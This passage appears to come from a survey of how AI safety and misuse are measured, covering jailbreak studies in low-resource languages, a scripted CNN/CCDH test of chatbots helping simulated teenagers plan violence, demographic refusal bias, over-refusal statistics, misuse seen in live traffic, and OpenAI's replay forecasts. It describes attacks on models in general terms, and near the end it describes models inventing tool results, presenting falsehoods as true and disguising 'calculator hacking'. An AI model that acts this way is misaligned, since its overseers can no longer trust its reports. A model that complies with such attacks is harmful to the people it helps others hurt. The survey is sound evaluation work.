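Safety training has historically worked best in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put the same 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 in several languages. The model helped with less than 1% of them in English and about 53% in Zulu. Developers have since paid more attention to this weakness, so these figures are probably out of date. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testers from several countries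 ran over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages on two open-weight models. The strength of the safeguards still varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated graders varied too, which makes it harder to tell how much of a measured gap is due to the model.

How well a model helps can depend on the user's dialect, even within one language. For *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 reasoning and coding problems. Nearly all the models they tested did worse on the rewritten versions than on the originals.

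The product around the model also matters, as Claude Opus 5's lower rate of harmful answers on claude.ai showed. A model that refuses a request in conversation may also comply when it can act. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared models as chatbots with the same models controlling a web browser. On 100 harmful behaviours, GPT-4o refused most requests as a chatbot but attempted most of them as a browser agent. GPT-4o is old now, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a refusal rate from chat applies to a product with tools.

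### CNN's test with invented teenagers

CCDH and CNN tested how chatbots respond when a user's apparent age and earlier messages both point to danger. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. CCDH published its report, *Killer Apps*, in March 2026.

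Each conversation followed a four-question script, described in Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*. "Daniel" in the United States or "Liam" in Europe first asked a question that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past acts of violence, a specific target, and finally weapons. The researchers also added cues such as racist remarks and slang from misogynist forums, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

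The main finding is that eight of the ten chatbots gave guidance on the last two questions more than half the time. All ten together helped in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged the user in 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*

| Product | Result | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of cases | Disputed the method without explaining why |
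| Meta AI | Helped in 97% | Said it had taken steps to fix the problem |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% | Called the method "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated the model |
| Gemini | Helped in more than half | Said the test used an older model |
| Copilot | Helped in more than half | Said new safety measures had improved its answers |
| Character.AI | Helped in more than half | Pointed to its notices that characters and conversations are fictional |
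| Replika | Helped in more than half | Said the app is only for adults and that it was studying the findings |
| DeepSeek | Helped in more than half | Did not reply to CNN |
| Claude | Refused in more than half | Said it regularly reviews its safety measures |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in more than half | Said it regularly reviews its safety measures |

Claude was the only chatbot that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. In its summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reprints, CCDH says that Claude and My AI "consistently refused", but that is a generous description of any product that merely refused more often than not.

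One scoring rule raised the rates. Some chatbots began to answer, then deleted the text and refused. The researchers counted such a response as help if they copied usable information before it disappeared. The rule is defensible because a real user could do the same, but it gives a product little credit for a filter that works a few seconds late.

Much of the help was also information that most people can get by asking, such as the address of a senator's office or a list of shops that sell knives. It was dangerous only because of the earlier messages. Several chatbots responded to those messages with concern and suggested mental health support, but then answered the next question. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, but these exchanges were only four questions long.

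None of the published accounts includes a test in which an adult with no sign of distress asks the same last two questions, so we can't tell how much the boy's age or state of mind changed the answers. We also can't tell whether the chatbots that refused were responding to signs of danger in the conversation or would have refused even a parent who wanted a map of the same school.

The test used a fixed script, whereas an expert would have adapted to each refusal, and hardly any real teenager sends this sequence of messages. The three-quarters figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a teenager, even an angry one, is to get help with an attack. Gizmodo fairly called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Answers within a scenario share most of their wording, so each product's result rests on closer to 18 observations than to hundreds. That is too few to make a difference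 between 97% and 100% meaningful, but the difference between 100% and less than half is too large to be chance. That larger difference shows that a product can refuse this script much more often than most of these did.

KORA Benchmark has a language model play a child and talk to real apps in their default settings, with four conversations for each of 26 risks. Unlike a script, the simulated child can react to what the app writes. But with only four conversations, the failure rate for any one risk can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so only the combined score over all 104 conversations is reasonably precise.

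### Who gets refused or served worse

Models also respond to details about the user that have nothing to do with danger. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of its supposed users. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user was younger, female or Asian American, and more likely to refuse to argue for a political position that the user would probably dislike. Even support for a particular American football team changed the refusal rate, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it.

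Models can also refuse harmless questions, which protects nobody. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked three models ordinary questions about science and common misconceptions, along with invented biographies of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.6% when there was no biography. Models also gave such users less accurate answers.

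Both studies used models that their developers have long since replaced. Later work has found similar effects with other study designs, though it mostly measures the quality of answers rather than refusals. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in how people write all changed models' answers on subjects that included medicine, law and salaries. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in medically insignificant ways, such as adding typing errors or uncertain language. Models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise the patient to manage the problem at home.

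Applying the 2024 percentages to current products would be a mistake, and a biography pasted above a question is a cruder signal than a real person's writing. Results across several models and methods still support the weaker claim that identical requests can get different treatment depending on who seems to be asking. A benchmark that never varies the user can't detect this.

### Refusing acceptable requests

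To test for over-refusal, researchers write acceptable requests that look like harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 of these, such as questions that use a violent verb in a technical sense, and 200 harmful requests for contrast. Llama 2 refused 38% of the acceptable requests outright with the system prompt Meta had recommended, and 14% without it. Rates for current models can be much lower, such as the 0.09% and 0.47% for Claude Opus 5, but these come from a different set of requests.

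A model can mistakenly help malicious users or refuse honest ones, because both often send much the same words. For example, of 1,000 questions about drug overdoses, 50 might come from people who want to poison someone and 950 from nurses, parents and students.

| | Model helps | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Acceptable aim | 931 | 19 | 950 |

The model helps 20% of the people with a harmful aim and refuses 2% of everyone else. Nearly a third of the people it refuses (19 of 59) have no harmful aim.

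| | Model helps | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Acceptable aim | 855 | 95 | 950 |

Five fewer would-be poisoners get help, but 76 more honest users get no answer, about 15 for each poisoner denied help. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the answer would have helped the poisoner and what happens to a parent who needed it quickly.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 follow the same pattern. The consumer site's rate of facilitating harm was 2.2 percentage points lower than the rate without standing instructions, while its over-refusal rate was 0.38 points higher. The effect of these differences depends on the mix of requests. If a product received 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 acceptable ones like those in Anthropic's tests, it would give 22 fewer harmful answers and 380 more mistaken refusals at the consumer site's rates. With equal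 numbers of harmful and acceptable requests, it would prevent almost six harmful answers for every additional mistaken refusal.

Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more acceptable ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models for *OR-Bench*, a collection of 80,000 acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between refusal rates on harmful and acceptable prompts.

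A developer can reduce wrongful refusals and harmful answers at the same time if the model or its filters get better at telling requests apart, as Anthropic did when its later filters refused less traffic and let fewer attacks through. A developer can also change what the model does in doubtful cases. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers train a model to give as much help as it safely can, so a doubtful question might get a general answer without the dangerous details. They report better safety on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, along with more helpful answers. Partial answers also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because they are neither refusals nor full compliance.

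Both error rates are accurate only if someone has correctly decided which requests are acceptable, and people often judge this inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the human ratings that developers use to train models. When they removed the raters whose answers were least consistent, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So some of what a benchmark counts as over-refusal may be correct refusal, and vice versa. An over-refusal rate of 0.09% therefore applies only to requests like those in the test, and is probably a poor guide to requests on which careful people disagree.

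### The same model with different people

To benefit from a model's help, a user has to ask for the right thing and understand the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name possible causes of the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

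| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Comparison with the control group | No better | No better |

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full description, but people using the models did not. Users left out important symptoms and failed to pick the right condition from the several a model suggested, which partly explains their poor results. Based on the models' scores alone, users would have been expected to name almost three times as many correct conditions as they did.

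Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models prompted to simulate patients. The models did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. This is a problem for any test that uses a simulated user, including KORA's simulated child, because a language model may give clearer explanations than the person it stands in for.

All three models are now old, and better ones may prompt users for missing symptoms more often. The participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have, and a patient in pain might describe it more fully. But newer models will not necessarily close the gap, since part of it comes from how people use them. People should have the same difficulty with harmful tasks too, as they did in the biology uplift trials, where models alone often outscored the novices using them. A jailbroken model's score on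 a knowledge benchmark can therefore overstate what an unskilled user would get from it.

### From group rates to a population rate

If refusal rates differ between groups of users, an analyst can still calculate one rate for a whole population by weighting each group's rate by its share of the requests:

population rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where *r* is the refusal rate in a group, *w* is the group's share, and the shares add up to 1. Survey researchers call this reweighting, and use it when the people who answered a poll don't match the electorate.

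Suppose 90% of the harmful requests to a product are in English and 10% are in other languages. If the model refuses 95% of the English requests and 80% of the others, its refusal rate across all harmful requests is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%. An accurate benchmark entirely in English would give 95%, and an equally accurate one with the same number of requests from each group would give 87.5%, because their mixes of languages differ from the product's.

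The product then becomes popular abroad, and the share in other languages rises to 40%. The developer also releases a new model that refuses slightly more in both groups.

| | English | Other languages | Overall at 90/10 | Overall at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| New model | 96% | 82% | 94.6% | 90.4% |

With the old model, the change in users alone would raise the share of harmful requests that get help from 6.5% to 11%. With the new model, the developer would see the refusal rate fall from 93.5% to 90.4% and might conclude that the update had weakened the safeguards, although it had strengthened them for everyone. The developer can avoid this mistake by reporting the groups separately or by holding the mix of users fixed when comparing models.

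The weights for the overall refusal rate must be shares of harmful requests, which can differ from shares of users. If speakers of other languages are 10% of users but each sends three times as many harmful requests as an English speaker, they account for 25% of harmful requests, and the old model's overall refusal rate is 91.25%. For over-refusal, the weights must be shares of acceptable requests.

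An error in a small group's rate also affects the overall rate more as the group's share of requests grows. If the 80% rate comes from only 50 test requests, its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. That adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the overall rate when the group sends 10% of the requests, but more than 4 points when it sends 40%.

Real populations divide in many ways at once, which makes them harder to analyze than two groups. Chu and colleagues found that the effect of a task depended on the topic of the text, so an analyst can't safely measure the two separately and combine them. Their ten topics and nine tasks make 90 combinations. Testing each combination in ten languages, with 100 requests per language, would take 90,000 tests, even without varying the user's age or the product. Most combinations are probably too rare to matter, but an analyst needs to know which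 ones people use. Researchers can measure a refusal rate for any group they can imitate, but they need real traffic to measure what share of harmful requests comes from that group.

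## What live traffic shows about misuse

People who misuse AI models rarely volunteer for research. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from conversations that users agreed to share and from cases that developers choose to describe.

### Conversations that users made public

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections, totaling 2,224,629 conversations. About 89% came from LMSYS, a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Most of the rest came from ShareGPT, where people posted conversations they liked, and from red-teaming events at the hacking conference DEF CON.

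Software scored how toxic each side of a conversation was, and Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations by these scores.

| Label | Rule | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | User and model both toxic | 36,288 | 1.6% |
| Unsuccessful jailbreak | Only the user toxic | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| Normal | All others | 2,114,400 | 95.0% |

The 1.6% is not a misuse rate, because toxicity software detects things like insults, threats and obscenity. It could miss a polite request for help with a poison and count an obscene love story as a successful jailbreak. Creo and colleagues ignore users' intent because they consider it too hard to measure reliably.

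They then compared the complexity of jailbreaks and ordinary talk in a sample of 103,981 conversations. They measured users' messages on 12 scales, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how easily a language model could predict the text. Of the 36 comparisons between the three groups, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length. In a random pair of one message from a successful jailbreak and one from a normal conversation, the longer message would come from the same group about 60% of the time. People at the jailbreaking events also did not write much more complex messages than the general public.

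The study by Creo and colleagues supports the claim that most people in these logs who got toxic answers got them with ordinary-looking messages. Its evidence doesn't establish their broader conclusion that human ingenuity puts a practical limit on jailbreaks. The scales describe how a text looks, which may have little to do with how hard it was to think of. The toxicity label also misses any attack that gets prohibited help in polite language, so the subtlest attacks may be counted as normal conversations. And because the label doesn't require a trick, it counts many plain harmful requests as jailbreaks, though such requests have no reason to be complex.

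In WildChat, users' messages stayed about equally toxic over time, but the models' answers became noticeably less toxic in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to an update of the models. A developer can therefore reduce violating outputs even if its users' behavior doesn't change.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examines 609 conversations with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female university student. Users had posted screenshots of these conversations in an online community, and three Korean speakers labelled each user's purpose. In 300 conversations the user was just chatting. Of the others, 109 were technical tests, 70 were attempts to draw Luda out on social issues, 59 were attempts to "tame" her or treat her as a girlfriend, 51 were harassment or hate speech, and 20 were attempts to extract personal information. About half of the posted conversations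 were tests of some kind, but the share among all of Luda's conversations was probably lower, since people tend to post what is funny or shocking.

Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge each user's purpose. It matched the human label only 38.1% of the time, largely because it labelled conversations as tests when they were not. A grader that always answered "no test" would have been right 49.3% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but people also find the task hard, and the researchers had already dropped 30 conversations because the human labellers could not agree.

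### Who is missing from the logs

Interviews can reveal motives that don't appear in logs. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers started with people who were prominent in online discussions of jailbreaking, and those people suggested others. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google employees, an artist, a game designer, several students and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that models might do.

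Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious. This fairly describes the people they interviewed, but a fraudster would be unlikely to publish jailbreaks on social media and discuss them on a recorded video call. Even among the hobbyists, people who were not men were harder to recruit, and only four of the twelve approached agreed to take part.

The interviews still help in interpreting traffic. If many jailbreaks come from people who enjoy finding a system's limits, a developer that counts every jailbreak as misuse will overestimate how many people want to do harm.

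The public logs probably underrepresent serious misusers. WildChat's users were told that their conversations would be published, so anyone planning a crime had an obvious reason to go elsewhere. Most of the conversations in LMSYS and WildChat are also from 2023 and 2024, before developers added their strongest filters, so they don't show how today's misusers respond when a filter stops them.

### What developers can see

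Developers have far more conversations to study, but reading them would invade users' privacy. In 2024, Anthropic described a partial solution called Clio. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and analysts see the descriptions and sizes of the groups that remain.

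Clio can find misuse that isn't visible in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups of conversations that are too small, so it is better suited to finding common or coordinated misuse than a lone poisoner with an unusual plan.

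Developers have also published some rates for sensitive conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. These users are at risk, and most are not misusing ChatGPT, but the figures show that a developer can publish rates for a rare and private subject. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures these conversations could change the numbers significantly. Comparable figures for people who want help with fraud or weapons are hard to find.

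Developers publish information about misuse mostly in threat reports, which describe individual operations that their investigators found and stopped. In February 2026, OpenAI described romance scammers, people posing as lawyers and US officials, and several influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Those mundane editing requests showed OpenAI's investigators more of the operation than the refused request alone would have.

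In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more technical case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers hid their purpose by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Published cases of misuse are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but not of how common it is, because investigators find some operations more easily than others and companies choose which ones to describe. The cases also show only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

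OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The company based this on internal signals, which may undercount scammers. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam is easy to recognise, whereas a scammer may only ask for a friendly letter. If OpenAI recognised every check but only a third of the scammers' conversations, a measured ratio of three to one would mean the two uses were equally common.

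### Why a count of bans is not a rate

The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how many people misuse the product, how many of them it catches and how many accounts each of them has. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a product in one quarter, with one account each, and the developer catches 10% of them, so it bans 1,000 accounts. In the next quarter, another 10,000 people misuse the product, but they have two accounts each, and the developer catches 20% of them and bans both accounts. It bans 4,000 accounts that quarter, although the number of people misusing the product hasn't changed.

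Second accounts complicate ban counts. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The number of bans also tends to grow with the number of users.

Reports to the authorities are equally hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Nobody can turn this into a rate without knowing how many users and images OpenAI checked, and how well. A better classifier could even reduce the number of flagged images without any change in abuse. In OpenAI's early tests of a new one, reviewers had 48% fewer images to check but found about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

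Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its police referrals. An increase over earlier quarters might only mean that the company had become more willing to make them. It had good reason to be, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised that year for not alerting police to alarming conversations connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

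OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report's counts would be much more informative if OpenAI also published the number of active users, any changes in its rules or detection methods, and an estimate from a random sample of conversations.

### The Wall Street Journal's report on poisons and biological weapons

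In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer, and that some had received usable instructions. The report is the most detailed public account of ordinary users seeking this kind of help, but much of it comes from unnamed sources.

The evidence is strongest for the requests themselves. OpenAI's own statistics indicated that most were about poisons, according to Antena 3's long Romanian summary of the *WSJ*'s reporting. US federal law doesn't require AI companies to report such requests to the police. Nobody appears to have published the conversations, so outsiders can't check what the users asked or what ChatGPT told them.

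IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* relies on unnamed sources for its most alarming details. Employees described some instructions as simple enough for a high school biology student to follow. People familiar with the matter said that experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". They also described a user who got detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and then said he intended to kill his parents. They said OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities.

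Some coverage exaggerated these claims. The headline of Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* refers to hundreds of deadly accurate answers, but the Journal's sources described only some of the answers that way. The number of users who got usable help is not public.

OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could hurt people, and that it tests them before release. It said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information, and notifies the authorities when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. These statements are consistent with the Journal's account, since a model trained to refuse may still answer some requests. They also don't show how many of the requests succeeded.

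The Journal also reported a dispute about how often ChatGPT should refuse requests. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. If this is accurate, some of the harmful answers were a foreseeable consequence of reducing over-refusal.

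Nothing in the coverage suggests that these users needed an elaborate jailbreak. If the sources are right, people without expert skill sometimes got dangerous help on topics that developers claim to guard closely. This is consistent with experts needing many hours to find universal jailbreaks, because a poisoner may need only one or two good answers. Making a poison can take much less laboratory skill than building a virus, so the trial in which novices gained little from models offers only weak reassurance about poisons.

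The users' intentions are less clear. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the Journal strongly implies these were real uses of ChatGPT rather than tests, but does not fully explain how OpenAI detected them. People also sent similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the Journal's sources could not say whether those users wanted weapons or were only testing the chatbots' limits. The man who spoke of killing his parents is the clearest case of a harmful aim, though he may not have meant it.

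"Hundreds" also includes only the people OpenAI noticed. The company built a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, so part of any increase since then may come from better detection. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 900 billion a year. If 500 people each sent one such prompt in a year, about one prompt in 1.8 billion would be of this kind, and a random sample of a few million would almost certainly contain none. OpenAI could find these people only by searching for them, and those who say plainly what they want are the easiest to find. The Journal's report therefore shows that some people with apparently harmful aims ask openly, but it doesn't show that most of them do.

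### Correcting a count for grader error

A developer that wants a rate has to grade a known number of conversations and then allow for the grader's mistakes. Two properties of the grader matter. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

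flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are true cases, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of the true cases and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others. About 8% of the 1,090 flags are correct, and the flagged rate of 0.109% is nearly 11 times the true rate. The correction gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.01%, which matches the true rate.

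This calculation works only because we knew the specificity exactly. If the specificity is 99.89%, the grader raises about 1,100 false alarms and flags 1,190 conversations in all. A developer that still assumes 99.9% will calculate a true rate of about 0.021%, more than twice the correct figure. If the specificity is 99.91%, the same calculation gives a rate slightly below zero.

| Real specificity | Flags per million | Rate after assuming 99.9% | True rate |
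|---|---|---|---|
| 99.91% | 990 | −0.001% | 0.01% |
| 99.90% | 1,090 | 0.010% | 0.01% |
| 99.89% | 1,190 | 0.021% | 0.01% |

People would have to check about 380,000 harmless conversations to measure a grader's specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. They would also have to repeat this whenever the traffic changed, because the grader may raise more false alarms on medical questions than on recipes, or in Korean than in English.

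Having people check the 1,090 flags is much easier. If they judge correctly, they will confirm 90, and the developer can divide by the 90% sensitivity to get back to 100 without needing to know the specificity. Checking the flags also reduces sampling error. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the 95% range for the true number would be roughly 28 to 172 per million with the formula alone and roughly 79 to 121 with checked flags.

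Sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because the ten missed cases are scattered among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. The developer can instead test the grader on conversations already known to be harmful, or look for missed cases with a second grader that works differently. Both methods probably overestimate sensitivity, because the cases nobody has recognised are likely to be the hardest to detect.

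### Misuse that the count leaves out

Even a perfect count of prohibited answers would leave many users' intentions unknown, so a developer could publish a range for misuse. If reviewers found that 20 of the 90 confirmed cases clearly had a harmful aim, 30 were clearly innocent and 40 were uncertain, the range would be 20 to 60 cases. OpenAI runs controlled access programmes for approved researchers, according to IBTimes UK. If more legitimate biologists used these programmes, a dangerous request on the ordinary product would be stronger evidence of a harmful aim.

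A user can also spread a harmful project over many requests that look harmless one at a time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that examining each user's requests together is a promising but far from complete way to detect this. It works less well if the user has several accounts. A developer can link some of these accounts through shared payment details or similar prompts, as Clio did with the spam network, but linking accounts aggressively will sometimes connect unrelated users and requires collecting more information about everyone.

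Samples of live traffic can also miss private conversations. The samples that Williams and colleagues used left out temporary chats and business accounts, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores no conversations at all. People who misuse a model may prefer these options. If 10% of conversations are outside the sample and misuse is ten times as common there, the true rate is 1.9 times the measured one. Where its agreements with customers allow it, a developer could reduce this gap by grading such conversations as they happen and keeping only the totals, but nobody could check the grader's decisions later.

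Nobody can count misuse this way when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer receives no record of the conversations. This also makes the traffic of closed products harder to interpret. If harmful requests to ChatGPT fell by half after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, some users might have given up, while others might have moved to a model that nobody monitors. Surveys and studies of criminal forums could give a rough idea of how many people move. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers, but that would cover only the offenders they catch.

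## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer can count violations in live traffic only after releasing a model, when some harm may already have happened. Deployment simulation estimates the violation rate before release. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often that reply breaks the rules.

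### How the replay works

The method has five steps.

1. **Sample the openings.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Look for new failures.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
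4. **Fix the graders and estimate the rates.** The researchers add any new failure to their list and freeze the instructions for each grader. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** They run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

If the graders changed between the forecast and the check, either the model or the grading could have caused a difference in the results. Using the same graders doesn't make them accurate, so a successful forecast predicts the rate at which they flag failures, which may differ from the true failure rate.

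The study used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all held between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast failure rates for each of the three later models from conversations with its predecessor. Of the 20 failure categories, 11 cover prohibited or unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine cover misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

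OpenAI made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered a new set on April 20, the day before it first looked at the real results. OpenAI therefore did not produce the final forecasts entirely before release.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI usually tests for prohibited content with challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one did, a developer might expect more failures in use. The researchers compared this method with replay in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories in each of three releases.

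| Real change in the rate | Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay correctly predicted the direction of five large changes that the challenging prompts missed, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, replay would come out ahead in all five cases about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the cases are not independent. Three of the five concern extremism, where the challenging prompts could not predict a direction because neither the old nor the new model failed on any of them. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes.

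The 12 out of 13 figure covers only rates that changed substantially. Before release, a developer knows which changes replay predicts but not which rates will change substantially, so the figure overstates how much the developer could rely on a forecast. Judging by the published rates, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

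The audit for new failures also had one success, when the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking. In this behaviour, which was new in GPT-5.1, the model uses a web browser as a calculator and disguises doing so. OpenAI could therefore have learned of it by running the audit before the release. The researchers call this limited evidence because it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

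OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all 60 forecasts. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast will correlate well because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

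### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat that simple assumption, but their test did not support the prediction. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

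| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning suggests is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it more than tripled. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The strongest evidence for replay was its correct prediction that invented tool results would become about three times as common.

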